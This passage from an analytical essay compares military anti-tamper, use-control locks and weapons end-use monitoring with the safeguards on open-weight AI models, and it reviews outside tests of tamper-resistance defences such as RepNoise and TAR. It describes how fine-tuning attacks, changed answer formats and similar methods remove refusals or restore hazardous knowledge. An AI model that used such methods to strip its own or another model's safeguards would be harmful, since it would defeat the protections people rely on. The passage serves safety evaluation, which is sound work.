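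The researchers tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. In a model with 800 million weights, removing a module had about the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data. The reduced model also resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one and better than one that had unlearned the subject.

That test gave the attacker only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more tokens to recover some of the ability. They also measured cybersecurity ability by how well the model predicted research papers in the field, so the experiment does not show that GRAM can separate the ability to attack a network from the ability to defend one.

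A developer that releases a reduced version has to delete the module from the file, because users can switch a disabled module back on. GRAM differs slightly from pure omission because the shared part of the network learns from some sensitive text and may retain some of it.

### The cost of putting it back

Omission gives a different kind of assurance from tamper resistance. Let *E* be the cost of extracting a capability that is hidden in a model, *A* the cost of acquiring the material needed to teach it, and *T* the cost of the teaching. An attacker will choose the cheaper route, so the capability costs

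min(*E*, *A* + *T*)

if the developer has only hidden it, and *A* + *T* if the developer has left it out.

Suppose an attacker can teach a model a missing capability by spending $20,000 on training material and $50 on fine-tuning. If the developer uses an unlearning method to suppress the capability, and extracting it appears to cost $100,000, the attacker can still teach it to the model for $20,050. If someone then finds a trick that extracts the hidden knowledge for $20, the attacker's cost falls to $20. Had the developer left the knowledge out of the model, the cost would stay at $20,050, because there would be nothing to extract.

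A developer that relies on hiding a capability therefore has to worry about every attack that anyone might invent. A developer that omits it has to estimate how hard the missing material is to find and teach, which depends less on attackers' ingenuity. But *A* + *T* also limits the protection omission can provide, because an attacker who can meet that total can restore even a perfectly omitted capability. Suppression of the kind Glarou and Jaggi tested can raise the limit by making the model slower to learn, but that is a form of resistance, and someone may find a way around it.

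All this assumes that the omission is complete, because any knowledge left in a model gives an attacker a head start. An inspector can open an export tank's turret and confirm that it contains no uranium, but nobody can list everything a model has inferred from its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from scattered quotations. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warns that filtered biological models might still hold enough knowledge in their internal representations to enable misuse.

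The effort needed to obtain the missing material also varies greatly. Assembling good training examples for a weapons technique that only a few specialists understand might take years and attract attention. Obtaining the missing material for the protein models took almost no effort. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to models, but most of the sequences relevant to their own experiments are already public.

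## Keeping control after transfer

A supplier that leaves a capability out of a product denies it to both the buyer and anyone who captures the product. If the buyer is meant to have the capability, the supplier can hand it over and try to keep some control afterwards. It can do this by remaining the source of something the holder needs, such as a code or regular deliveries, or by retaining a right to inspect what the holder does. Military GPS receivers, for example, need keys that change, and Iran's F-14s needed spare parts, which the United States provided until it cut off the supply.

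### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or attached to an American nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs largely because it had stationed nuclear weapons with its allies. Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found allied aircraft ready for take-off with working American nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When one sentry told the inspectors he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

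With a PAL, an ally can guard the weapon and load it onto an aircraft while the code stays with American commanders. The armed forces resisted the idea for years but eventually accepted it because the locks let them spread weapons out in a crisis without giving up control over their use.

The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks, and later electronic versions took six digits and then twelve. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so someone trying one every second would find the right one in about six days on average. Designers therefore made the weapon disable itself after a limited number of wrong attempts.

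The designers of permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, worried more about someone bypassing the lock than guessing the code. Later designs put the PAL deep inside the weapon, and any attempt to bypass it would disable the weapon until it was returned to the factory. By the 1980s, American specialists believed that even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code, though outsiders cannot check this. The Department of Energy's official definition of *Use Control*, the wider set of measures that includes PALs, is more cautious and refers to "precluding or delaying" unauthorised detonation.

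A lock also depends on the people who run it. In 1974, when two NATO members were close to war with each other, the American defence secretary learned that many of the nuclear weapons stationed abroad still had no PALs. Fitting them all took two more years. A former launch officer said that the unlock code at American missile silos was eight zeros for years, although the Air Force has denied it.

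The military was reluctant to adopt permissive action links (PALs) partly because a weapon that needs a code is useless if the code does not arrive. The Navy did not use PALs on its submarines at sea, where capture was unlikely and communication unreliable. It relied instead on procedures that involved most of the crew.

### Licences, re-transfer and inspection

Most exported weapons have no such lock. A Ukrainian soldier does not need a code from Washington to fire a Javelin anti-tank missile, so American control depends mostly on promises and inspections.

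The American government supplies weapons to foreign governments itself or licenses companies to sell them. In both cases it attaches conditions and has a programme for checking that the buyer meets them. According to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), the Pentagon monitors government-supplied equipment under Golden Sentry. The State Department checks commercial sales under Blue Lantern, both before and after it issues a licence.

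The buyer must get the State Department's written consent before passing the equipment to anyone else, disposing of it or using it for a different purpose. A European ally, for example, cannot give its American missiles to Ukraine without that consent. The condition also covers broken equipment. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025) describes how damaged Javelin launch units go from Ukraine to American contractors, who repair them or remove their military function. That transfer also needs written consent.

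The government uses licences to choose buyers and monitoring to check on them. Anti-tamper is a separate condition of export under Directive 5200.47E, in case an opponent gets the equipment anyway.

GAO's *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests*, an overview archived in 2020, treats anti-tamper, export controls and foreign military sales as parts of one effort. It reported long-standing coordination problems among the agencies involved and said the anti-tamper and foreign sales programmes still needed ways to measure their effectiveness. Without such measures, officials had no good basis for deciding whether to spend more on inspectors or on protective coatings.

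### Counting missiles in Ukraine

The Pentagon applies enhanced monitoring to 21 types of equipment that are especially sensitive or easy to divert. Eight of these types have gone to Ukraine, including Javelin and Stinger missiles, Switchblade attack drones and night-vision devices. American officials are supposed to check each item by serial number within 90 days and then once a year, and to inspect the buyer's storage sites.

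The war made this very difficult. The American embassy in Kyiv closed in February 2022, and its staff could not resume even limited inventories inside Ukraine until October. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps ‘delinquent’ tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024) reported that the Pentagon inspector general had found that the United States had not properly tracked more than $1 billion worth of weapons. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found a large improvement within a year.

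| | 2 June 2023 | 31 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of items under enhanced monitoring | $1.69 billion | $2.61 billion |
| Value of items with overdue inventories | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Share of items overdue, by number | 60% | 12% |

An overdue item is not necessarily missing. Two-thirds of the items overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and 91 per cent of those had never been inventoried. Over half of the uncounted items were expendable, and the inspector general thought Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of them before anyone began recording serial numbers.

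The figures improved largely because Ukraine started sending quarterly reports. Self-reporting was probably the only practical method near the front, but it is weaker evidence than an inspection because the holder supplies it. American staff found 421 items that Ukraine had first listed as lost, destroyed or used up and later listed as on hand. That looks more like wartime bookkeeping errors than theft, but a dishonest holder could make such entries on purpose.

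Equipment that other countries had passed on to Ukraine was harder to track, and 30 per cent of it had no inventory data. The Pentagon and the State Department had never agreed on who should tell the monitoring offices about approved transfers, so one part of the government could approve a transfer without the people responsible for counting the weapons knowing about it.

The Special Inspector General's review for April to June 2026 reports that the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse in Ukraine. This is reassuring about smuggling and corruption but reveals little about capture, because the Pentagon does not count battlefield losses as diversion. The finding would still hold if Russia had captured a Javelin in battle and taken it to a laboratory. Ukraine has agreed to report suspected captures, which at least gives the United States a chance to respond.

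Staff still cannot travel close to the front, so the State Department bureau that supports Ukraine's police and border guards relies on its local partners to check equipment there. The bureau has had no outside monitor since a contract ended in March 2023, and in mid-2026 it was still looking for one.

Record-keeping also worsened in Israel, where the United States had a working system before the war in Gaza. Defense News (2025) reported that an inspector general found the Pentagon had records for 44 per cent of the items under enhanced monitoring in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the war. Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in the country.

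Ukraine's need for more missiles gives it a strong reason to cooperate with the inspectors. Someone who has downloaded a complete AI model needs nothing more from its developer. To keep similar leverage, a developer would have to hold something back.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

The closest equivalent to a PAL is a model whose weights arrive encrypted and run only on approved machines. When such a machine starts, a protected chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip, a process called attestation. The developer's server compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If it matches, the server sends the decryption key, and the machine decrypts the weights in memory that its other programs cannot read.

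The developer could approve only software that includes a filter, so a user who removed the filter would not get the key. An open release cannot enforce a filter this way. The developer could also refuse to approve fine-tuning software, or approve it only for certain customers.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* describes this approach for companies that want to run AI on their own premises. It treats the release of weights as a "renewable lease", which expires if the machine can no longer show that it is in an approved state. The lease limits how long a thief can use a stolen machine, much as an expiring key limits how long an enemy can use a captured GPS receiver.

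A shorter lease gives someone who steals the machine less time to use the model, but it also gives a hospital that loses its internet connection less time before its model stops. If the lease lasts *L* days and the theft or outage happens at a random moment, the thief and the hospital each have *L*/2 days on average. Microsoft notes that disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation and have to enforce the rules locally. To enforce a lease locally, the machine would also need a clock that its holder could not turn back.

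The weights are most exposed while the model is running. Microsoft warns that a computer's administrator may be able to read the decrypted weights unless the protection covers the whole path they take through the machine, including the specialised chips that do most of the calculation. Someone with physical access to the machine has other ways to attack it, which software measurements may not detect. Attestation also does not stop a user from persuading an approved model to do something harmful.

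A successful attack would also do more damage than getting around one PAL, which gives the attacker a single usable weapon. Someone who extracts the weights from one machine can run them on any suitable computer without the lease, and can give copies to anyone else.

Casper and colleagues expect what they call hardware locking to help with safety only in niche applications. They point out that it needs highly specialised hardware, which smaller developers may not be able to afford, and that the infrastructure would be hard to maintain because open-weight models and the tools around them change often.

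Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could in principle remove the need to trust the user's machine. The developer could publish an encrypted model but remain the only one able to encrypt requests for it, so every request would have to pass through the developer's service. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can practically handle only models with tens of millions of weights. A model with 70 billion weights is about a thousand times too large.

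### Models split between user and server

A developer can also give users some of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server. The user's computer runs its layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, which runs the remaining layers. Neither side can produce an answer alone, so the developer can cut off a user by refusing to run its layers.

Splitting a model makes it slower, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token needs at least one exchange between the two computers. If an exchange takes a twentieth of a second, an answer of 600 tokens will take an extra 30 seconds. The user also can't work offline, and being able to do so is often the reason for wanting the weights.

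It's also unclear how well the missing layers stay secret. An attacker can record the server's inputs and outputs, then train substitute layers to give the same results. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models. Nobody has established how much harder this becomes with a larger model or when the developer keeps more of the layers. Most research on split models has had other aims, such as fitting large models onto small devices or hiding the user's data from the developer.

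The owner of a GPS key keeps replacing it, but the missing layers always do the same calculation, so each answer gives an attacker more evidence about them. Even if the developer retrained the model, a good copy of the old layers would still work with the part the user already has.

### Staged access

With staged access, a developer gradually lets more people use a model and watches what they do with it before deciding whether to publish the weights. The developer might start with a few outside testers, then sell access over the internet, and later let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers. If it finds a serious problem, it can still change the safeguards or cancel the release.

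Casper and colleagues argue that a company planning to keep its model closed will want to block harmful data during fine-tuning. If the company is instead rehearsing for an open release, it may prefer to allow that data, because it needs to see how people would misuse the published model.

A rehearsal takes time, and it may miss the most dangerous users. A patient attacker who expects the weights to appear in six months has no reason to reveal an attack during the trial. Some developers have also given the weights themselves to a limited group, but control then depends on every member. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights were on public file-sharing networks within about a week.

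*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access in which a developer has to show that a model is safe before opening it further. It acknowledges that there are no common standards for this, and that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A careful developer can control only the timing of its own release, not that of its competitors.

None of these arrangements is an open release. Users cannot run the whole of a split, hardware-bound or homomorphically encrypted model independently, so Casper and colleagues say such models are not open-weight in the usual sense. They consider these methods only as steps toward publication. Staged access becomes an open release only at its last stage, when the developer gives up the control that the earlier stages provided.

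### Export law and model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced export licensing specifically for model weights. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known for restricting exports of AI chips, also required a licence to send certain closed weights abroad. The requirement applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for many companies based in the United States and allied countries.

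The rule did not cover published weights, however large the model, because American export law generally does not restrict published information. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send one copy of its weights to a foreign data centre, but not to post the same file online for anyone to download. This looks perverse if the aim is to keep a capability away from an adversary.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. Without a replacement, the position at the end of 2026 is the same as before January 2025. No licence requirement names model weights, although a company can still break the law by dealing with a sanctioned party or helping a foreign weapons programme. Publishing weights requires no licence, with or without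 the 2025 rule.

Even a government that wanted to license published weights would find it hard to use the methods it applies to missiles. An export licence covers a particular transfer, so officials can ask who will receive the item and why they want it. A developer that publishes a file does not know who will download it. A ban on re-transfer would also be hard to enforce. If an army gives away a missile, an inspector may notice that it is missing, but someone who gives away a copy of a model keeps the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

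A government could still forbid a developer from publishing weights, but that control would apply before transfer. It would not affect weights that are already public or that a developer in another country publishes.

### What remains after publication

Developers often publish weights under a licence of a different kind, a set of terms that users accept when they download the file and that may, for example, forbid military use. The terms can help deter a company with customers, assets and lawyers, because it could be sued, but they do much less to deter a foreign army. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama models even though the licence prohibited it.

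To enforce such terms, a developer first has to show that a suspect model was derived from its own. A watermark is the nearest equivalent to a missile's serial number. It is a pattern in the weights or in the model's behaviour that identifies the model or even a single copy. Researchers have also developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and Casper and colleagues suggest that such methods could help to enforce licences. Watermarks have to be hard to notice and survive changes to the model, and achieving both is difficult. The developer also needs some access to the suspect model, which an army running it on a closed network is unlikely to provide.

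The websites that host models have more immediate power because they can delete a file without going to court, but they have to find it first. Hugging Face, the largest such site, had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and Casper and colleagues report that platforms like it can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. A model's name and description may not reveal what its uploader trained it to do, so the platform may have to test it, and thorough testing is expensive. Deletion mainly stops casual users, and anyone who has kept a copy can upload it again under another name.

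## Testing whether a safeguard holds

A website that wants to remove dangerous models has to test them first by attacking them, and a developer has to do much the same to find out whether a safeguard will survive publication. One successful attack proves that the safeguard can fail, but if every attack fails, the tester knows only that the safeguard resisted those attacks with the resources the tester used.

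A limited result can still be useful if the tester states the limits. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. From this, a jeweller can tell that the safe is enough if an alarm brings the police in ten minutes, but not if the shop is left empty for a weekend.

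### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, the American standard for modules that hold cryptographic keys, has four security levels, which NIST calls "qualitative". A Level 1 module can be software on an ordinary computer and needs no physical security, according to Konfirmity, a compliance company. Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, such as a seal that breaks when someone opens the case, and separate roles for users. Levels 3 and 4 add the sensors and automatic erasure that would matter after a capture.

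A seal helps an owner who can inspect the module afterwards, for example in an office where a visitor might have opened it overnight, but it doesn't help an army whose radio is in a foreign laboratory. A module can therefore meet Level 2 and still be unsuitable for the battlefield, so a buyer has to know what each level protects against.

To get a certificate, the manufacturer sends the module to an accredited laboratory, which checks it against the requirements for the chosen level. The certificate means that a particular version of the module met those requirements. It doesn't include an estimate of the time or money an attacker would need to defeat the module, and both could differ greatly between two Level 3 modules.

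Certificates also go out of date. Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* lists all validations under the previous version of the standard as historical from 21 September 2026. This is because the government replaced the standard, not because anyone broke the modules. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) also has procedures for revoking a validation and for dealing with flaws discovered later. When a module is affected, an office can replace it, but an army cannot if the enemy already has it.

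### Points for the attacker's effort

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, come closer to measuring what an attack requires. Under this scheme, "secure" means resistant to an attacker of a stated potential (TU Graz, 2024, lecture slides).

*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes how evaluators rate the effort needed to attack the chips in products such as bank cards. They look for the easiest attack that works, then score it on the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the chip and access to the chip that it requires.

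Evaluators score each attack in two phases. In the identification phase, an attacker devises the attack, shows that it succeeds, and writes a step-by-step script. In the exploitation phase, a second attacker follows the script on another chip. The points for time are as follows.

| Time taken | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
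| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| More than four months | 6 | 10 |

An attack that takes six weeks to devise and three days to repeat gets 5 + 4 = 9 points for time. Evaluators add the points for every factor in both phases. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body, a total of 15 or less earns the chip no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means the chip resists attackers with basic potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic potential, 25 to 30 moderate potential, and 31 or more high potential.

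A score is much more informative than a pass or a fail, but it depends partly on the evaluators' judgement. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, and a foreign intelligence service could easily put more work than that into a captured device. Evaluators may extrapolate to longer attacks only if they have measurements to support the estimate. The manufacturer can challenge their scores, and the certification body settles any disagreement.

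The scheme also allows evaluators to call an attack "not practical" if it would take too long to be useful. An attack that takes a week to extract the key from a stolen bank card is worthless if the bank cancels lost cards within days, but even a year-long attack may be worthwhile if the whole system shares that key. ENISA suggests three to five years as a cautious general limit, because a generation of cards lasts roughly that long. A weapon's designer similarly compares how long the captor would be delayed with how long the owner needs to recover. For larger devices in sealed cases, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adds the attacker's window of opportunity, which for captured equipment stays open as long as the captor likes.

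In 1991 IBM engineers proposed a simpler scheme that sorts attackers into three classes. Class I consists of clever outsiders, who know little about the system and usually exploit existing weaknesses. Class II consists of knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and good tools. Class III consists of funded organisations, which can assemble teams of specialists, design new attacks and recruit people from Class II. Designers can use the classes to state quickly whom a device should keep out, but the classes don't measure the time or money an attack would take. Missile designers normally have to plan for Class III.

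The attacker classes are less useful for published weights, because a Class III team could remove a model's safeguards and post the result for Class I attackers to download. In a similar case, where the first attack reveals a master key that every chip shares, the smartcard scheme awards no points for exploitation because the attack script can include the key. By the same logic, a rating for an open-weight safeguard should count only the work of the first person to break it.

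### Repeating the tests of RepNoise and TAR

Model safeguards have no comparable rating. Casper and colleagues report that no standard procedures yet exist for testing models against tampering, so the first evidence about a defence usually comes from the people who designed it. Qi and colleagues checked how reliable such evidence was for two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise makes a model's activations on harmful text resemble noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks.

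Qi and colleagues first tested RepNoise, using its designers' own model, code, data and settings. The original code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order, so the test gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues put the examples in random order and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful result was almost as bad as the unprotected model's. The original result was within the range of the new ones, so the designers had reported it correctly but had not tried the attack often enough to see how much the results varied.

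Repeated trials matter because an attacker can keep the best result and delete the rest. If an attack works one time in four, a researcher who tries it once has a 75 per cent chance of concluding that the defence held. An attacker who tries it five times has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup>) of succeeding at least once.

TAR had the same problem. Its designers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the score on hazardous biology questions to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each scored above 60 per cent. The ordinary Llama model scores about 70 per cent, and guessing would give 25 per cent.

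The results also depended on details that may have seemed unimportant. Both defences failed more consistently when the researchers switched to a widely used training program, and a slight change in the attacker's settings made one unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently. Fine-tuning on biology text that TAR's designers had meant to leave unaffected also restored much of the hazardous score, which suggests that the model still contained the knowledge. In some of the original tests, the attacker seems to have failed because the first few training steps damaged the model, which is a much less dependable protection than removing the knowledge.

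An attacker could bypass the safeguard in TAR's first public version without fine-tuning the model. The model scored no better than guessing on questions in the usual format, but over 45 per cent when the researchers changed the format slightly and had people or another AI model read the full answers. TAR's designers trained the second version after removing the stray biology material from the ordinary text, and it no longer had this weakness.

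Qi and colleagues also asked the second version 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and it often replied with nonsense. It scored 4.8 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 74.4 for the ordinary model, and 21.1 per cent on programming, compared with 54.7. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects, 18.8 per cent of them on one test, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary model. The original tests of general knowledge had shown a less severe loss than the one in mathematics.

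Tamirisa and colleagues at first said that their defence, TAR, could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but their revised paper reports consistent protection for only 500. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that even a weak one could help stop honest users from removing safeguards by accident. They object to claims of durability that don't specify which changes to the weights a defence can survive.

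### Nine attacks on 21 models

Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, testing nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights each. Five of the models had extra defences. Two of the nine kinds of tampering were harmless fine-tuning, included to represent accidental tampering. For each combination of attack and model, a program ran 40 trials to find the most effective settings.

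Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This rule matters because it is easy to produce a model that agrees to everything but is no help. Without the rule, the versions of an eight-billion-weight Qwen model with the highest harmfulness scores included one whose score on the general test had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent.

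All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. One attack was the most effective on 14 of them, but several others were nearly as effective, so blocking that attack alone would not have helped much. In a smaller trial, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version under the same attack. Larger models may be no safer, although this trial covered only two of them.

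TAR did best among the five models with extra defences: its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But even before an attack, it scored only about 0.18 on the test of general ability, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Of that difference, 0.08 came from answers that weren't in the required format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Specific and convincing answers also raise the harmfulness score, so part of TAR's apparent resistance may come from poor writing.

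Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, using the settings each defence's designers had recommended. Two of the defences lowered the Llama models' general ability scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 and still left the models highly harmful after an attack. Booster, SDD and two others made almost no difference to the average harmfulness of two of the models. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

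Some of these methods were designed to resist weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried an attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2 per cent harmful examples, and adjusted two of the defences to resist it. Booster then cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

TamperBench tests whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests after tampering. Its results don't show how well data filtering works, since a filtered model might stop refusing and still be unable to answer correctly.

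### Longer attacks

Carlini and colleagues advised in 2019 that anyone testing a defence should check whether doubling the attack's length makes it more successful. They knew of few realistic cases in which an attacker could make 100 attempts but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues applied this advice to fine-tuning.

The researchers applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) separately to each of four models with seven or eight billion weights. They attacked each of the 24 defended models at three learning rates, for 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models in the same way. Each run trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times over, in 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run.

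Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, but the smallest rise was only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rise of 0.372 is better evidence that the defences failed, and so is the comparison with undefended models. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

These four runs at the highest learning rate show how much the outcome varied.

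| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never passed 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

With Vaccine, the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one the developer had released. CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse when it is fine-tuned for harm, but here the model kept most of its ability. VAA on Qwen3 came closer to a successful defence, because the attacked model ended up performing roughly as well as guessing.

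VAA on Zephyr was the exception to the general weakness, as harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. However, the defence substantially reduced the model's general ability before anyone tampered with it. The undefended Zephyr scored 0.664 for general ability, and if guessing scores about 0.25, the defence removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

The researchers ran each attack only once per setting, with one set of harmful examples and a limited training budget. Longer training might have broken VAA on Zephyr, and different examples might have broken it sooner. The study did not include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. The attack was also simple and did not try to exploit the weaknesses of any particular defence, so the results probably understate what a skilled attacker could do.

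### Developers' claims and outsiders' results

Casper and colleagues found that designers claim much more resistance to fine-tuning than outside testers have confirmed. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best result that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred steps. Defences that lasted longer usually seriously damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency.

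This gap can arise even when designers are honest, because they know which attacks they had in mind and tend to stop improving a defence once it passes their own tests. Outsiders choose their attacks after seeing the finished defence, as a real attacker would. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but that result also comes from the team that trained the models, which is a reason for outsiders to test filtering too.

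The number of training steps is a poor measure of how hard an attack is, since each step takes so little computing. Some researchers count steps, while others count tokens, computing or effort, which makes their results hard to compare. A smartcard evaluator would also ask how much skill the attack took and how hard it was to get the data.

Most tests cover only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this view of tamper resistance is incomplete, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can instead manipulate its prompts or internal activity, which takes far fewer resources and leaves the weights unchanged. TamperBench included one attack on internal activity, which had a fairly mild effect on models with seven or eight billion weights. Casper and colleagues list several other ways of altering a model, such as removing some of its weights or merging it with another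 model, that researchers have hardly tried against anti-tampering defences.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what an attacker would gain. This can show whether a failure would matter, but not that a safeguard works. Huber and Scott similarly advised that a weapon's owners should normally presume it compromised once it is captured.

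Few developers had published such tests by early 2026. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that the leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested what their models could do without safeguards. In a paper published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

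For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. In IBM's terms, this is a Class III attacker. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role, using the company's best training methods. They reduced refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero with little loss of ability, so the refusal training did not stop them. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

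The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. A model rated "High" in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On four more tests, run with help from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model with access to a web browser.

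The extra training made little difference to hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. The altered model did slightly better on the hardest puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model remained behind o3. None of the models succeeded on five simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the hardest set. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching public code for weaknesses, but risky for someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

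OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and the results contributed to its decision to publish. The company stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it assumed an attacker with far more money than most academic tests do and brought in outside evaluators. It also did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

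The tests may still have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that they used simple tools, and that they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The published weights also stay the same while training methods and the software around them improve, so an attacker in late 2026 might make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did in its 2025 tests.

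Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing a model with existing ones. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, risk could rise to a high level through a series of releases that each add only a little. They therefore recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

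## What can be guaranteed, against whom and for how long

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it described the attacker it had in mind, so readers can work out which attackers the results cover. They can't do this when a developer only calls its model "tamper-resistant".

Here, a guarantee means a claim that names the attacker's access, the attacker's budget and the period for which the claim holds. In symbols, it says that for every attack *a* that someone with access *X* can carry out for no more than *B* before time *T*,

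*H*(*a*) ≤ *h*,

where *H*(*a*) is how much harmful help the model gives after the attack, and *h* is the most that the developer considers acceptable. A ruined model gives none.

| Claim | Access | Budget | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will guess a 128-bit key | The encrypted data, without the key | A trillion guesses a second | About five billion billion years, on average |
| A TL-15 safe will stay shut | The outside of the safe | One expert with common burglary tools | 15 minutes |
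| TAR will keep a model from relearning hazardous biology | All the weights | 500 steps of fine-tuning, by methods like those its designers tried | None given |

The claim for TAR specifies no period because the weights don't change over time. But attackers' methods do, and nothing makes an attacker stop at 500 steps. Testing also can't confirm a claim about "every" attack, because a tester can try only some of them.

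Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers not only by their money but also by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure and time. Zhang wants developers to write this description before they test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise, a developer whose safeguard fails against experts can decide afterwards that the safeguard was meant to stop only beginners.

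Even a company that keeps its weights private may be unable to give a guarantee against a strong attacker. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

### The argument

The case that published weights allow weaker guarantees than military hardware has five steps:

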